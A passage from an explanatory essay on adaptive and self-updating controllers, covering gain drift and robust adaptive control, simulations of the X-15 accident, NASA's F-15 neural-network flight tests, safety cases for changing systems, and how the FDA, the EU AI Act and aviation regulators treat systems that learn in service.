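In their example, the controller was designed for a simple lag, which is stable at any positive feedback gain. The simulated system also had some fast dynamics that the model omitted, much as a model of an aircraft might leave out the flexing of its tail. These made the loop unstable at a gain of about 17, which looked like a generous margin because the correct gain was 1.

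The adaptation rule was, in essence,

change in gain per second = γ × e × y

where y is the output and γ sets the speed. Suppose the output matches its target apart from a small vibration n that averages zero. Then e = n and y = target + n, so the product is

n × target + n²

The first term averages zero, but n² is never negative, so the gain keeps rising although the controller has nothing useful to correct. A second gain, applied to the command, rises with it and keeps the average output close to its target, so the system appears to be working well until it goes unstable. By a rough calculation, with γ = 1 and a vibration of ±0.5 at the frequency where the loop is most vulnerable, this takes less than two minutes.

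Solutions to this problem became known as *robust adaptive control*. One is a *dead zone*, which stops adaptation when the error is small. With a threshold of 0.6, the controller would ignore the vibration at first, but it would also leave real errors below 0.6 uncorrected. Designers can instead add *leakage*, which constantly pulls the gain back towards a chosen value, much like a common machine learning technique for keeping weights small. Leakage stops the drift but may keep the gain from reaching its best value.

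A limit on the gain is easier to audit, because the vibration cannot push a gain capped at 10 up to 17. But engineers have to know that 10 is safe, and designers had liked adaptive control partly because it required less advance knowledge of the aircraft. Another approach leaves the rule unchanged and relies on commands that vary enough to keep the gains near their correct values.

These methods guarantee that errors stay within a range that depends on the size of the disturbance. This is weaker than guaranteeing that errors will vanish, but it applies to more realistic systems. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) describes a related weakness, that a controller is fragile if it treats its current estimates as correct, as one reason for robust adaptive control. A reinforcement learning policy that updated itself in service could be fragile for the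 same reason.

### Flying the X-15 again in simulation

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether the aircraft would have survived the 1967 flight with a modern adaptive controller. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft left its planned path and dived to the ground with the MH-96, but completed the flight with the new controller.

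The new design started from a gain schedule for ten points along the planned flight and added an adaptive correction. Once the adaptive values passed a set size, an extra term pulled them back. The controller also calculated how much of the error came from surfaces that had reached their limits, and did not adapt to that part, because raising a gain cannot move a surface already at its limit. In the simulated failure, the right surface could provide only the equivalent of 6° of movement instead of 30°.

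Dydek and colleagues' simulation does not support their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. It models a damaged control surface, whereas on the real flight the noise lowered the gains and switched off the steering rockets, which the simulated aircraft did not have. Adams's aircraft also came out of its spin, unlike the simulated one. The new controller used more measurements than the MH-96 and had a better non-adaptive foundation. Because the study did not test that foundation alone, it shows that the whole design can survive a severe failure, but not how much of the improvement came from adaptation.

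In 2010 the same researchers returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, using a controller with "gain-scheduled" in its name. *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, gives a stability result for combining adaptive control with gain scheduling. The result requires the commands to vary slowly enough, and a pilot's commands in an emergency may not.

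### A neural network that adapted in flight

NASA later tested adaptation on a modified F-15 fighter, using a neural network that changed its weights during flight. The flight software held one horizontal tail surface still to imitate damage. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, both with the adaptation on and with it off.

NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but that in roll the pilots tended towards *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements get out of step and reinforce each other. A pilot also learns how an aircraft responds, so a controller that keeps changing the response may undo some of that learning.

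*Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes the same risk in NASA's flight tests of adaptive controllers more generally. The system it evaluates reduces the effect of the pilot's commands when an oscillation is likely, and changes the force on the stick to alert the pilot. Adams had no such warning when the MH-96 switched off his rockets.

### A safety argument for a system that changes

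Developers normally build a safety case around one design. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed a structure for a system whose behaviour keeps changing. Its developers would have to support four claims:

- The system is safe in its present configuration.
- It can change its behaviour without introducing a new hazard.
- If it cannot do so, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
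- That state is itself safe.

The X-15 shows how hard it is to support these claims. When the MH-96 lowered its gains, it created a new hazard by switching off the rockets. When the tail surfaces began to oscillate, nothing reduced the gain automatically, although the pilot could have done so by hand.

Bragg and Habli set out the argument but leave the evidence for each claim to future work. They want the system to monitor *leading indicators*, signs that it is approaching danger, because accident statistics arrive too late. They also say that loose constraints increase the risk, but tight ones may prevent the system from finding a safer action than its designers knew about.

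They raise the possibility that the safety monitoring, and even the safety case, could evolve with the system, though they call the idea of a system that produces its own safety argument "highly contentious". A monitor that learned alongside the controller could share the controller's blind spots, as Waymo's Critic might. Engineers can test a fixed run-time monitor before release, but it still has to recover the system from any unsafe behaviour the controller may have learned since.

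### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. In 2019 it distinguished between *locked* algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, and *adaptive* ones, which change through a defined learning process. A locked algorithm corresponds to a frozen policy.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers obtain approval for some changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the authorised plan, it can release those changes without another application.

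For example, an insulin pump might predict a patient's blood glucose half an hour ahead. Its plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain the prediction network twice a year, but not to change the maximum dose or the intended patients. Each new version would have to predict at least as accurately as the last, overall and in every age group. It would also have to complete 3,000 independent simulated patient-days without a dangerous dose, which would show with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous doses in those conditions is below about one in 1,000 patient-days.

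Suppose the current version has an average error of 18 milligrams per decilitre overall and 19 for children. A retrained version lowers the overall error to 15 but raises the children's to 23, so the manufacturer cannot release it. The next version has errors of 16 overall and 18 for children and passes the dose test, so the manufacturer can release it under the plan. To raise the maximum dose, the manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA.

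A plan can also cover changes that the software makes automatically, including different changes on different devices, so in principle the pump could adapt to each patient. The manufacturer would have to specify in advance what could change, by how much, and which tests the pump must pass before it uses the new settings. These requirements limit the learning itself, whereas a safety filter limits only the resulting actions.

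### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A *high-risk* system must be assessed before it enters the market and again after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes that its provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so they do not require a new assessment.

The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk from *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a controller for an electricity network wrongly predicts that one district will overload, and repeatedly cuts its supply. Each cut prevents the controller from observing how much electricity the district would have used, which is the evidence that could correct its prediction.

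High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the controller keeps learning, an investigator would also need to know which weights it was using at each moment, but the Act does not explicitly require developers to save every set.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but EU regulators must take its requirements into account when they write rules under the separate laws for those vehicles.

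### Aviation guidance

Aviation guidance is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper of March 2024 covers models that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves reinforcement learning for later work and does not cover learning in service. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, drafted their joint standard ARP6983/ED-324 for models that finish learning before release, concentrating on learning from labelled examples.

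The FAA's roadmap sets out principles and plans but no method for certifying AI, whether it is fixed after training or keeps learning in service. So freezing a reinforcement learning policy removes one obstacle to certification but leaves no ready-made route, and even ACAS X needed its own standard.

### Do frozen systems go stale?

Freezing a controller has risks too, because it can become less safe as conditions change. Bragg and Habli point out that a safety case rests on predictions about the system and its surroundings, and that confidence in it falls when those predictions stop being true. Brakes wear, cities change their road layouts, and a fusion machine may run with plasmas that its simulator never included.

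Regular, reviewed updates can deal with much of this. If a car's brakes lose 0.5% of their force each month and its designers allowed a 5% margin, an update every six months corrects the controller's figure for braking force after a loss of only 3%. The National Academies describe continuous development methods in which experience in use informs the next design. Each version can still go through regression tests before release. Updates can also introduce faults, and a routine Waymo release caused its cars to drive past school buses.

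A fleet-wide update also cannot fit every car, because brakes wear at different rates. Each car could instead measure its own braking and put the result into a fixed formula, within limits engineers set. The car would still be learning in service, but only one number would change, and engineers could test the formula across that number's whole range before the car is sold.

Periodic updates cannot help an aircraft that loses a control surface in flight, because its controller has only seconds to respond. This is the strongest case for adaptation, and NASA tested it on the F-15. Even then, engineers can decide beforehand how far each gain may move and test the extremes with pilots and failed sensors. But the more thoroughly they do this, the more they learn of what they would need to design a gain schedule instead.
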